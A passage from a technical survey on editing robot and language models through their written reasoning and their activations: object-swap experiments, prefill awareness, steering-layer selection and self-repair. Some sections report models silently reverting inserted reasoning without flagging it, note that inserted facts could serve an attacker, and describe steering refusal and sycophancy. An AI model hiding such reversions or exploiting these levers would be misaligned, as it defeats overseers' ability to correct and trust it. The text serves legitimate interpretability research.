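Feedback did better than the fixed edit in five of the six rows. The exception was image noise in Cosmos-Policy, where the fixed edit more than doubled success. Hong and colleagues suggest that this disturbance is so distinct in the activations that a constant correction is enough. In LingBot-VA, feedback mostly avoided the harm the fixed edit did, but its small gains over no edit are within the margin of error. The researchers had expected weak results for LingBot-VA because a linear classifier could barely separate its normal activations from its disturbed ones. Across the models they tested, poorer separation went with smaller gains from steering, so a developer could measure separation before editing the robot.

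## Rewriting the reasoning a model writes before it acts

To steer a robot through its activations, someone must first find the right layer and direction. Some robot policies are easier to steer because they write out a chain of reasoning before each group of movements. A person can read and rewrite this chain before the policy uses it, along with the camera image and the instruction, to compute its movements.

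Zawalski and colleagues, who introduced this design in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also used human feedback to correct the robot's written reasoning once per run. Success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The instruction was correct throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what a robot does when its instruction and its reasoning disagree.

### Swapping objects in the instruction and the chain

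In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) created that disagreement in DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy with 2.9 billion parameters. It writes a short chain of reasoning, produces ten movements in one pass, and then writes a new chain from the new camera image. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, one of the four groups in the LIBERO benchmark. All ten take place in the same simulated scene, so the robot can't work out from the image whether to turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate.

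A program corrupts a text by replacing each object mentioned in it with another from a fixed list, leaving the other words unchanged. "Turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cream cheese box". The researchers ran 600 episodes in each of four conditions and scored every episode on the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3 |
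| Correct | The policy's own, with objects swapped | 76.5 |
| Objects swapped | The policy's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5 |
| Objects swapped | Correct chain inserted | 59.3 |

For the bottom row, the researchers ran the policy on the correct instruction and the current image, kept the chain it wrote, and discarded the movements. They then ran it again with the swapped instruction and the saved chain. They repeated this before every group of movements, so the chain stayed up to date with the scene.

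Inserting the correct chain recovered 47.8 percentage points of success. Success rose on all ten tasks, but unevenly. Turning on the stove went from 3.3% to 90.0%, while putting the wine bottle on the rack went only from 0% to 10.0%, compared with 91.7% in the clean runs. Trinh and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the chain, not the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. They predicted that a correct chain would leave success only 5 to 15 points below the clean runs. The gap was 38.0 points, and they report the prediction as falsified.

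Performance fell by 20.8 points when the chain was wrong but the instruction was correct. The researchers looked at five of these episodes, all attempts to turn on the stove. The robot failed in two, both times handling the cream cheese, which had replaced the stove in the chain. Skilled action on the wrong object is the more dangerous kind of failure. In the other three, the chain mentioned an object that wasn't in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. Most objects on the list are missing from this scene, so performance might fall further if the wrong chain always named an object that was present.

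### How much the movements depend on the chain

We can use the four success rates to roughly divide the influence between the instruction and the chain. Corrupting both lowers success by 85.8 points. If we count the chain's error first, it accounts for 20.8 of those points and the instruction's error for 65.0. If we count the instruction's error first, it accounts for 38.0 and the chain's for 47.8. The chain's share is therefore 24% or 56%, depending on the order, and 40% on average.

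The order matters because each text partly makes up for an error in the other. Corrupting the two texts separately caused drops of 20.8 and 38.0 points, but corrupting both caused a drop of 85.8 points, 27.0 more than the sum. The backup heads in GPT-2 small masked damage in the same way. If an editor corrects only the chain, the wrong instruction can still cause the wrong behavior.

This division is only approximate, because the conditions differ in other ways. The researchers' procedure for inserting a chain duplicated the markers around it, which never happens in normal use. At the one moment they checked, reinserting the policy's own chain changed the first movement by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that movement's largest component. They did not measure the effect on success. Part of the 38.0-point gap could also come from the conflict between the two texts, which might disrupt the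 robot without making it follow the wrong instruction.

The effect of editing the chain also depends on the image. In earlier runs, swapping objects in the chain lowered scores by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three groups of tasks, where the action depends less on language because the scene or the fixed type of task already narrows it down.

### Better reasoning, same success rate

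In another experiment on DeepThinkVLA, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (*When Reasoning Helps Action*, 2026) found no measurable benefit from a correct chain. They used LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the benchmark with extra objects and changed textures and lighting. They kept the instruction correct and replaced the chain in the same 100 episodes.

| Reasoning chain | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86 |
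| Corrected | 89 |
| Object names changed | 87 |
| Intended action reversed | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| None | 91 |

All these differences are within the margin of error. The edits changed the gripper command in 19% to 27% of the edited groups of movements, but not in the direction the text described. Even the policy's own reasoning predicted the gripper's movement poorly. After the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest.

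These results conflict less with those of Trinh and colleagues than they seem to, because a chain can be enough to redirect a robot without being necessary for its normal work. With a correct instruction, the robot can succeed without using the chain. The 47.8-point recovery came from runs in which the chain was the only text that described the right task. The mix of tasks may also explain some of the difference, since swapping the chain causes an average loss of about 8 points across the four LIBERO groups. But Karnik and colleagues put the effect of changing object names between a loss of 5 points and a gain of 7, so some disagreement probably remains.

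They also built a tool that improves the reasoning while the policy is writing it. A second model estimates from the image and the unfinished chain whether the finished chain will be correct. When its estimate falls below a threshold, the tool changes the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens:

$$\pi'(w \mid s) \propto \pi(w \mid s)\, e^{\beta\,(g(s,w) - \bar g)}$$

Here $\pi(w \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of writing $w$ after the text and image $s$, $g(s,w)$ is the second model's score for that choice, $\bar g$ is the average score of the ten candidates, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The tool can only choose among continuations that are already likely under the policy, which helps keep the text coherent.

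In DeepThinkVLA, the tool raised the accuracy of statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success over 1,509 episodes barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. In Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that also reasons in writing, the share of correct reasoning chains rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. The collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult clips, but only from 16.2% to 15.3% on the full set of 888, which could be chance. The tool also more than doubled the number of statements about braking on the difficult clips, so some of the benefit may come from greater caution rather than greater accuracy.

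### A sentence compared with a steering vector

Few experiments compare text edits and activation edits in the same agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so with gpt-oss-20b, an open language model. The model played a grid game in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it reasoned in writing before each step. The researchers cut the reasoning off partway, edited it, and made the model choose a direction immediately.

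One test combined the prompt from one situation with reasoning from another. The model mostly followed the reasoning, giving the action that matched it a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that matched the prompt. Another test added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the model's choice every time if it had given the action it would otherwise have taken a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

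Activation edits at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning were much weaker, although the researchers could decode from those activations how decided the model was. A steering vector for a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another situation worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The comparison somewhat favors adding a new sentence, which affects the network from the first layer on, while the replacement starts partway through.

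The forced choice also favored the text edits, because the model couldn't write any more reasoning before acting. When Okcu and colleagues tracked unedited reasoning, the model's preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. If a model can keep writing after an edit, its preferred action may change again.

### When a model rejects an inserted fact

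*CRANE* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) reports this in Vision-R1, a model that reasons in writing before answering questions about images. The researchers tried to replace facts the model had learned. The simplest method, in-context editing, puts the new fact in the prompt. In one example, the image showed the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, and the new fact was that the building is Brasenose College, Oxford. In its reasoning, the model identified the library correctly, acknowledged the new fact, and rejected it because of the image.

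Huang and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the model gave the new answer and based it on the inserted fact in its reasoning. With in-context editing, Vision-R1 succeeded on 57.2% of questions when the image was compatible with the fact, but on only 10.8% when the image contradicted it. They attribute the drop to the model's ability to produce reasoning against the fact. As support, they cite LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't reason in writing and scored 99.7% and 92.3%, respectively. However, Qwen2.5-VL has no built-in written reasoning either, and it scored only 23.7% and 6.1%. Written reasoning therefore can't be the only cause of the rejection, although it does make the rejection visible.

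Rejecting an edit can be correct. The library in the picture really is in Mexico, and a model that detects such conflicts is harder to mislead. But it will also reject a legitimate correction that the image seems to contradict. DeepThinkVLA has less opportunity to reject an inserted chain because it computes its movements immediately after reading the chain. However, it generates a new chain for every ten movements, so an editor has to repeat the edit each time, much as the researchers did with the Sokoban agent's plan.

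Vision-R1 learned to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked blocks. Most edits to its weights or internal routing destroyed this format.

| Editing method | Outputs with a valid format (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 0 |
| LoRA (trains small matrices added to the weights) | 0 |
| WISE (sends some questions through an edited side network) | 0 |
| GRACE (looks up stored edits during the computation) | 0.5 |
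| LiveEdit (switches in small added networks) | 53.9 |
| In-context editing | 85.5 |

WISE also made 68% of the outputs repetitive or garbled. Huang and colleagues think the edited layers produce values that later layers never received while the model was learning the format, which would make this another case of off-distribution activations.

The usual way of scoring such edits, called teacher forcing, hides both problems. If $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ are the tokens of the desired answer to question $x$, the score is

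$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_w\, p(w \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}) = y_i\right]$$

At each token, the model receives the correct beginning of the answer and only has to predict the next token. It writes no reasoning, so it can't reject the fact or break the format. For contradictory images, WISE scored 99 points higher by this measure than when Vision-R1 wrote freely and another language model judged the whole output. Fine-tuning passed the judge's test on 68.7% of questions with compatible images, even though the format check found no valid output. The judge presumably accepted reasoning outside the marked blocks, so a broken format doesn't always mean the reasoning is missing.

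Huang and colleagues' method, CRANE, trains Qwen2.5-VL once to use inserted facts, then retrieves the relevant fact for each question. Training used 6,000 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning. When the image contradicted the inserted fact, the model received extra reward for using a word such as "however" and referring to the fact. The success rate was 96.9% on contradictory images and 90.5% on compatible ones. On multi-step questions with contradictory images, the model used the inserted fact as an intermediate step 96.9% of the time but reached the correct final answer only 40.8% of the time.

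The worked examples alone were enough for the 96.9% success on contradictory images. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to ignore irrelevant facts, which it did on 68.1% of unrelated images, up from 50.1%. In training, the model was supposed to follow the fact whenever a relevant one contradicted the image. It therefore learned to defer to relevant text, not to judge which source was right, although the researchers describe the training as teaching it to arbitrate between image and text. An attacker who could insert facts would benefit from this deference as much as a developer would.

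### Whether models notice altered reasoning

An edit can also fail because the model recognizes the change. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They altered half of the chains and warned the models that this might happen. The changes ranged from inserting one irrelevant step to replacing the whole chain with another model's.

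Models' accuracy at detecting changes to their reasoning was generally only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, most models could not reliably tell when the second half of their reasoning was missing. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to other models' reasoning, and without a warning they did no better than chance. On one question set, when the researchers told them that there was a change and asked where, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. For a deleted or paraphrased step, accuracy was in the low single digits.

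Napa and colleagues could not test proprietary models, which they expected to do better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) included some in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless preferences such as whether a model favors independent or blockbuster games. They inserted reasoning in favor of the option that a model normally rejects and let the model continue. They could not write into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they put an imitation of it at the start of the visible answer, which may be easier or harder to recognize than text inserted into the hidden reasoning.

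When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 35% of the inserted passages and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With the strongest prompting, it identified 95%. It reverted to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it did not flag the inserted text. A developer who checked only for reports of tampering would therefore miss many of the failed edits. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they reverted. Imitating a model's style might therefore hide an edit without making it more effective.

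### Editing a description of an activation

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) combines text editing with steering. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. An editor changes the description, rebuilds an activation from each version, and uses the difference between the two activations as a steering vector.

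Vitenko wanted models to spend less time double-checking their work. In one solved mathematics problem, Qwen3-1.7B was about to write a word of doubt such as "Wait" or "But" at 35 places. The descriptions of its activations there ended with a prediction of the text to come. Vitenko replaced each prediction with one in which the solution simply continued, and averaged the 35 differences into a direction $N$ of length 1. During later problems, the method adds this direction at every paragraph break after the first 255 tokens:

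$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert N$$

In the main experiments on this model $\alpha$ was 1, which makes the added vector as long as the activation itself.

A test using single edits at a quarter of that strength examined whether the meaning of the new description mattered. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the next paragraph began with doubt.

| Edit at one paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
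|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 96.5 |
| Description changed to predict doubt | 35.1 | 96.7 |
| Description changed to predict continuation | 6.5 | 74.2 |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5 | 94.1 |

Each edit had its intended effect where an effect was possible, and the random vector did not reproduce it. Vitenko did not test whether the description has to come from the model's own activation. Two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing, might give a similar direction. The autoencoder's reconstructions also captured only 30% of the variance in activations from reasoning, compared with 63% in activations from web and chat text.

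On grade-school problems from the GSM8K test, the method cut the number of tokens in whole solutions by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. Vitenko compared the method with several controls on the harder MATH-500 set.

| Method | Tokens saved (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited descriptions | 31.3 | −3.05 |
| Average difference between activations, without descriptions | 20.1 | −1.45 |
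| Prompt asking for concise solutions | 23.9 | −1.75 |
| Random vectors | −7.6 to −5.2 | 0.00 to +0.35 |

The random vectors made solutions longer, so the disturbance alone does not explain the savings. But the prompt is a strong alternative. It saved 34.9% of tokens on GSM8K with no clear loss of accuracy, and it does not require access to the model's activations.

Suppressing words of doubt doesn't always stop a model from checking its work. When Vitenko banned those words outright, the model in one example did its checking in Chinese. Steering at full strength also made the small model switch into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems.

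On those problems, steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points in all four model sizes, perhaps because it also removed checks that catch real errors. In the solution that supplied the steering direction, one "But" came just as the model's output pointed out that its calculated area of 624 contradicted the 288 given in the problem. Vitenko trained a probe to predict from the activations when a useful check was about to begin, and the probe scored 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. Yet turning off the steering at those moments preserved no more accuracy than turning it off equally often at random.

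## Choosing the layer at which to steer a language model

Vitenko's method, like most steering methods, ends by adding a vector to the residual stream at a layer the editor has to choose. The same vector can work at one layer and backfire at another. Researchers usually choose a layer near the middle of the network. Results from 2026 support the middle as a starting point, but the best layer differs between models and even between prompts.

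### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner went on to apply the simple vectors of the maze-solving project to language models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called the method activation addition. An editor runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations $h_+$ and $h_-$ at layer $\ell$. During later runs, the editor adds a multiple of the difference at the start of the new prompt:

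$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Turner and colleagues tuned both the layer and the coefficient $c$ by trial and error. They report that the middle layers worked best, as they had expected from earlier work. That earlier work included the maze paper, which had not compared depths.

A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the intended concept. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs:

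$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^+_{i,\ell} - h^-_{i,\ell}\right)$$

A typical pair contains the same question with two opposite answers. If the answer that shows the behavior is "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the rest, the difference between the two words is added in half of the pairs and subtracted in the other half, so it cancels out of the average. The editor adds the averaged vector at every token after the user's prompt, with a positive coefficient to strengthen the behavior or a negative one to weaken it.

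The recipe gives a vector for every layer but doesn't indicate which one to use. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes the thorough approach of trying each layer in turn. Many researchers rely on a rule of thumb instead. Fonseca Rivera and Africa, for example, injected their vectors about two-thirds of the way through each model because earlier work had suggested that depth.

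### Testing the case for the middle layers

Researchers usually give two reasons why steering works well in middle layers. Early layers still mostly represent individual words, so the model has not yet formed a concept, such as refusal, for the vector to strengthen. In the last layers, the next word is nearly determined, and little computation remains to turn the vector into coherent behavior.

In November 2026, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviors included refusing requests and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Raj used questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behavior. Let $B(\alpha, \ell)$ be the average probability of that answer, relative to the other one, when the vector at layer $\ell$ has strength $\alpha$. The selection had two stages:

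1. At every layer, Raj added the vector once and subtracted it once, and found the layer with the largest gap $B(+1,\ell) - B(-1,\ell)$.
2. In a window of nine layers around that one, Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2. The winner was the layer where the largest increase and the largest decrease in the behavior had the highest sum.

The chosen layers lay between 0.35 and 0.42 of the network's depth in Llama 2, 0.39 and 0.52 in Llama 3.1, 0.42 and 0.48 in Mistral, and 0.63 and 0.70 in Qwen2.5. None was very early or very late, which fits the usual explanation, but that explanation doesn't predict why Qwen's best layers come so much later. A layer setting copied from Llama 2 to Qwen would miss the best region entirely.

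*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences. The team measured how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in the steering vector. A tiny change along any of a few "sharp" directions causes large swings that vary from prompt to prompt, because the later layers amplify it. Changes along "flat" directions have weaker but more consistent effects. To compare layers, the team kept only the flat part of each vector, rescaled it to the original length, and counted the prompts for which it moved the output the wrong way. They judged this by the probabilities of the first word of the answer, averaged over ten steering strengths.

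By this measure, the best layer for refusal was 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. For toxicity the order was reversed, with layer 10 best in Qwen, 20 in Llama and 21 in Mistral. The two studies share three models and two behaviors, so their choices of layer can be compared.

| Behavior and model | Layers in the curvature study | Best of these | Prompts moved the wrong way there (%) | Raj's choice |
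|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Qwen2.5 | 10, 16, 20 | 20 | 71 | 18 |
| Refusal, Llama 3.1 | 10, 16, 20 | 10 | 31 | 13 |
| Refusal, Mistral | 8, 10, 12 | 8 | 25 | 13 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 50 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 25 | 16 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral | 19, 20, 21 | 19 | 59 | 13 |

The gap between layers 8 and 20 for refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. Azizi and colleagues tested only three layers for each combination, and in four of the six, the best layer was the lowest or highest tested, so a better one may lie outside that range. For Mistral, they tested refusal only at layers up to 12 and sycophancy only at layers from 19 up. Raj could choose from every layer, and the layers chosen for refusal were only five apart.

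Some of the "best" layers also barely worked. At Qwen's layer 20, the flat vector moved 71% of prompts away from refusal. Vectors built from random directions moved 60% to 86% of prompts the wrong way in most conditions, so 71% is not clearly better than chance. The method did succeed in some cases, such as positive sentiment in Qwen, where the flat vector at layer 21 moved no prompt the wrong way at any strength.

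The studies may also use "refusal" for different behaviors. Azizi and colleagues used harmful requests, while Raj used multiple-choice questions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that a single direction could control the refusals that come from safety training, but it did not fully control refusals of harmless requests by models told to refuse everything. Even five directions built for the second kind of refusal did not control it reliably. Someone who looks up the best layer for "refusal" may therefore find a setting for a different behavior.

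### A separate layer for each prompt, or all layers at once

Even within one model and one behavior, a single layer may not suit every prompt. Positive sentiment in a film review may depend on concepts such as acting, and in a restaurant review on concepts such as flavor. A model may form these concepts at different depths. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured how much this matters for 13 behaviors in two models. They defined steerability as the slope of

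$$\log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-)$$

against the strength $\alpha$, where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behavior and $y_-$ is the other one. A slope of 1 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 2.7.

Steering each prompt at its ideal layer raised average steerability by 55% over the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The ideal layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in the Llama model and 6.5 in the Qwen model. These gains are an upper limit, because finding the ideal layer required testing every layer on the same prompt and knowing the desired answer in advance.

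A practical system has to predict which layer to steer, and Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the text of the prompt. With contrastive activation addition, the network raised steerability from 1.259 to 1.502 in Llama and from 1.493 to 1.675 in Qwen, gains of about 19% and 12%. The share of prompts that moved in the intended direction rose from 75.4% to 84.6% in Llama but only from 83.3% to 85.4% in Qwen.

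Steering every layer would avoid the choice, but the results are mixed. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write in a particular style, such as bullet points, elaborate analogies or archaic language. They then calculated how each layer's activations begin to change as the fine-tuning takes effect, and used the average change as a steering vector. The table shows how often the text had the requested style, averaged over the three styles.

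| Model | One layer (%) | All layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 35.4 |

The difference in Gemma is small enough to be due to chance. In Mistral, most of the loss came from analogies, which fell from 16.6% to 0.3%, while bullet points hardly changed. A classifier scored only the style, so these figures don't show whether steering all layers made the answers less accurate.

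The number of layers is also hard to separate from the strength of the edit. A vector added to the residual stream at one layer persists to the next unless something removes it. Adding similar vectors at three layers, each at full strength, therefore shifts the activations in the final layers about three times as far as adding one. A fair comparison would also include a single vector at triple strength and three vectors at one-third strength each.

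### Predicting a good layer without trial runs

Because trial runs take time, some researchers try to choose layers using the activations they already recorded to build the steering vector. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, ranks layers higher when examples with and without the behavior are easy to separate and the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the opposite, ranking layers higher when those differences vary widely.

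For each pair, they rescale the activations so that layers are comparable and compute the difference $\delta_i$. They treat each difference as a point in activation space and connect all the points by the shortest possible network of lines, a minimum spanning tree. The score of a layer is the total length of the tree:

$$s_\ell = \sum_{e \in \text{tree}} \text{length}(e)$$

Suppose the average difference and the rescaling stay fixed while a factor $\sigma$ scales the variation among individual examples. The tree's length then grows in proportion to $\sigma$. Separability falls, because it equals $B/(B + \sigma^2 W)$, where $B$ measures the distance between the two groups and $W$ the variation within them. Tree length and separability can therefore rank the same layers in opposite orders. The mathematics doesn't explain why greater variation should make steering more effective.

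Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six personality-related behaviors in five models, choosing one, two or three layers. Their plain score beat LayerNavigator in 7 of 15 comparisons, tied in 1 and lost in 7. A variant that scales every difference to length 1 won 10, tied 1 and lost 4. This result fits poorly with the theory, because they had criticized part of LayerNavigator's score for ignoring the lengths of the differences, and their more successful variant ignores them too.

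Testing candidate layers on labeled prompts still gave better results than the plain TopoSteer score, with an average of 81.25% for the intended answer compared with 78.90%. The whole evaluation took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4, but the extra time matters little to a developer who will use a steering vector many times.

### Where information is found and where an edit works

Choosing the most separable layer assumes that a concept is best changed where it is easiest to read. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested a similar assumption about facts. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the name of a fact's subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the normal activations at one layer to see whether the answer returns. The layers where restoration worked best were not reliably the best layers for changing the fact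 by editing weights. The tracing results hardly improved predictions of an edit's success once the edited layer was known.

Even when one layer can restore the answer, other layers may also be able to override it. A later layer can write a different answer into the residual stream, and an earlier one can change what the traced layer receives.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Phillip Guo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the location of an edit still matters if it is chosen by the right criterion. The paper compares edits to the components that look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, with edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in another format, and further training restored less of the old knowledge. This is probably because an edit near the output can block one way of expressing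 a fact while leaving the model able to express it in others.

Both studies concern facts, and a goal or a habit may work differently. A model can look up an athlete's sport from a name in one part of the text, whereas a tendency to refuse may depend on the whole request. More recently, Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of choosing layers for steering behavior. When they steered Qwen2.5-3B toward conscientiousness, LayerNavigator and a score based on separability alone both selected layers 21 to 23, and steering there gave the intended answer an average probability of 51.58%. Their unit-length variant selected layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.86%. These are the last three of the model's 36 layers, where steering should be least useful according to the usual explanation. This one example measures only the probability of a short answer, but it shows that the most separable layers can be a poor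 choice.

The same problem may affect comparisons between steering methods. Kunda and colleagues ran all the methods at the layer where text with and without the requested style differed most, relative to the variation within each group. Their own method produced the style in 46.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for an older method, contrastive activation addition. If the older method works better at another layer, its true disadvantage is smaller.

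### What stronger steering costs

After Raj had chosen a layer for each model and behavior, the remaining question was how strongly to steer. The raw coefficient $\alpha$ is a poor guide because activations differ in size between layers and models. A vector of length 10 is a large disturbance to an activation of length 50 but a small one to an activation of length 200. Raj therefore also reports the relative strength

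$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the length of the steering vector and $r_\ell$ the typical length of the unedited activations. In the two examples $\eta$ is 0.2 and 0.05.

Raj measured competence with MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which test knowledge and common sense. For each permitted loss of accuracy, the procedure chose the steering strength that changed the behavior most while keeping all three tests within the limit. To be cautious, Raj used the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each change in accuracy. The chosen strength then had to pass on new questions. The 56 cases covered every combination of four models, seven behaviors and two steering directions.

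| Permitted loss (percentage points) | Cases with a usable strength | Behavior confirmed on new questions | Competence confirmed | Both confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages are shares of the cases with a usable strength. Most of the improvement comes from raising the limit from one point to three. At the strictest limit, the effect on behavior nearly always held up, and failures came mainly from a loss of competence.

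Some of those failures may come from statistical uncertainty rather than a real loss of accuracy. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. Overall accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change still extends about 1.1 points below zero, so the edit fails a one-point limit. Raj acknowledges that the cautious bounds may explain part of the low success rate.

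The three tests also missed some of the damage. At the settings chosen under the three-point limit, accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, though each case used only 64 problems and the drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63% on average. It tended to rise more when the edit was stronger relative to the activations, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

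Raj also let the models write freely at the same settings and had another language model rate each behavior from 0 to 4.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Adding the refusal vector did not increase refusal, and the hallucination vector raised the hallucination score whether Raj added or subtracted it. Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj subtracted the refusal vector, and on 5 of 24 when Raj added the hallucination vector. Raj left these prompts out of the ratings, so the table understates the damage.

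Steering at the middle layers may also change behaviors that the editor wanted to leave alone, which a search for the strongest effect would not reveal. In a separate experiment, Raj steered one behavior and measured the other six, using the same relative strength of 0.2 at seven depths. The other behaviors changed by an average of about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. The best steering layers in three of the four models are close to the 0.42 depth, where a vector probably has more influence on everything.

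Raj fixed the layer before measuring competence, so the study doesn't show whether a slightly less effective layer would have been safer. Steering at a neighboring layer might produce slightly less of the intended change and cause much less damage, but Raj would never choose that layer with this procedure.

### A procedure for choosing a layer

These results suggest the following steps for a developer who can run the model many times:

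1. Build a vector at every layer and try each one in both directions, scaling the vectors so that the relative strength $\eta$ is the same throughout. Use prompts that played no part in building the vectors. Keep several promising layers, including some outside the middle third.

2. For each of these layers, plot the change in behavior against the loss of competence at several strengths. Include tests that played no part in choosing the strength, and have the model write full answers. Compare the layers at an equal change in behavior, then confirm the chosen setting on new prompts.

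3. Count the prompts that move the wrong way, since an average can hide them or even have the wrong sign. In one test by Azizi and colleagues, a vector meant to make Qwen refuse harmful requests more often lowered its refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. At layer 10, reversing the vector raised the rate only to 68%. Removing the sharp part of the original vector, which typically makes up 1% to 5% of its squared length, raised it to 98%. The repaired vector still needs testing on harmless requests. In a separate test at a lower strength, it raised wrongful refusals from 4% to 11%.

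4. Repeat the test with random vectors of equal size. In Raj's experiments, these had almost no average effect on behavior, while the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124. A stricter control keeps the original pairs of examples but randomly swaps which answer counts as showing the behavior. In Llama 3.1, the real vector clearly beat the random vectors in 90.6% of settings but the swapped ones in only 53.1%.

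## How language models compensate for edits

An edit at a well-chosen layer can still lose its effect. Later layers can restore part of what the edit removed, and the model can return in later sentences to a topic that a steering vector suppressed. Further training can also rebuild a behavior through a different mechanism.

### Repair within one forward pass

Researchers first saw this kind of repair in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the main heads that supply the right name, backup heads supplied it instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of repair in Chinchilla 7B, a larger model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

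The researchers measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because damage can spread. In the examples shown, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Feed-forward layers near the end of the network, which normally lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

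McGrath and colleagues named the later attention layer's compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Others had suspected it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole cause.

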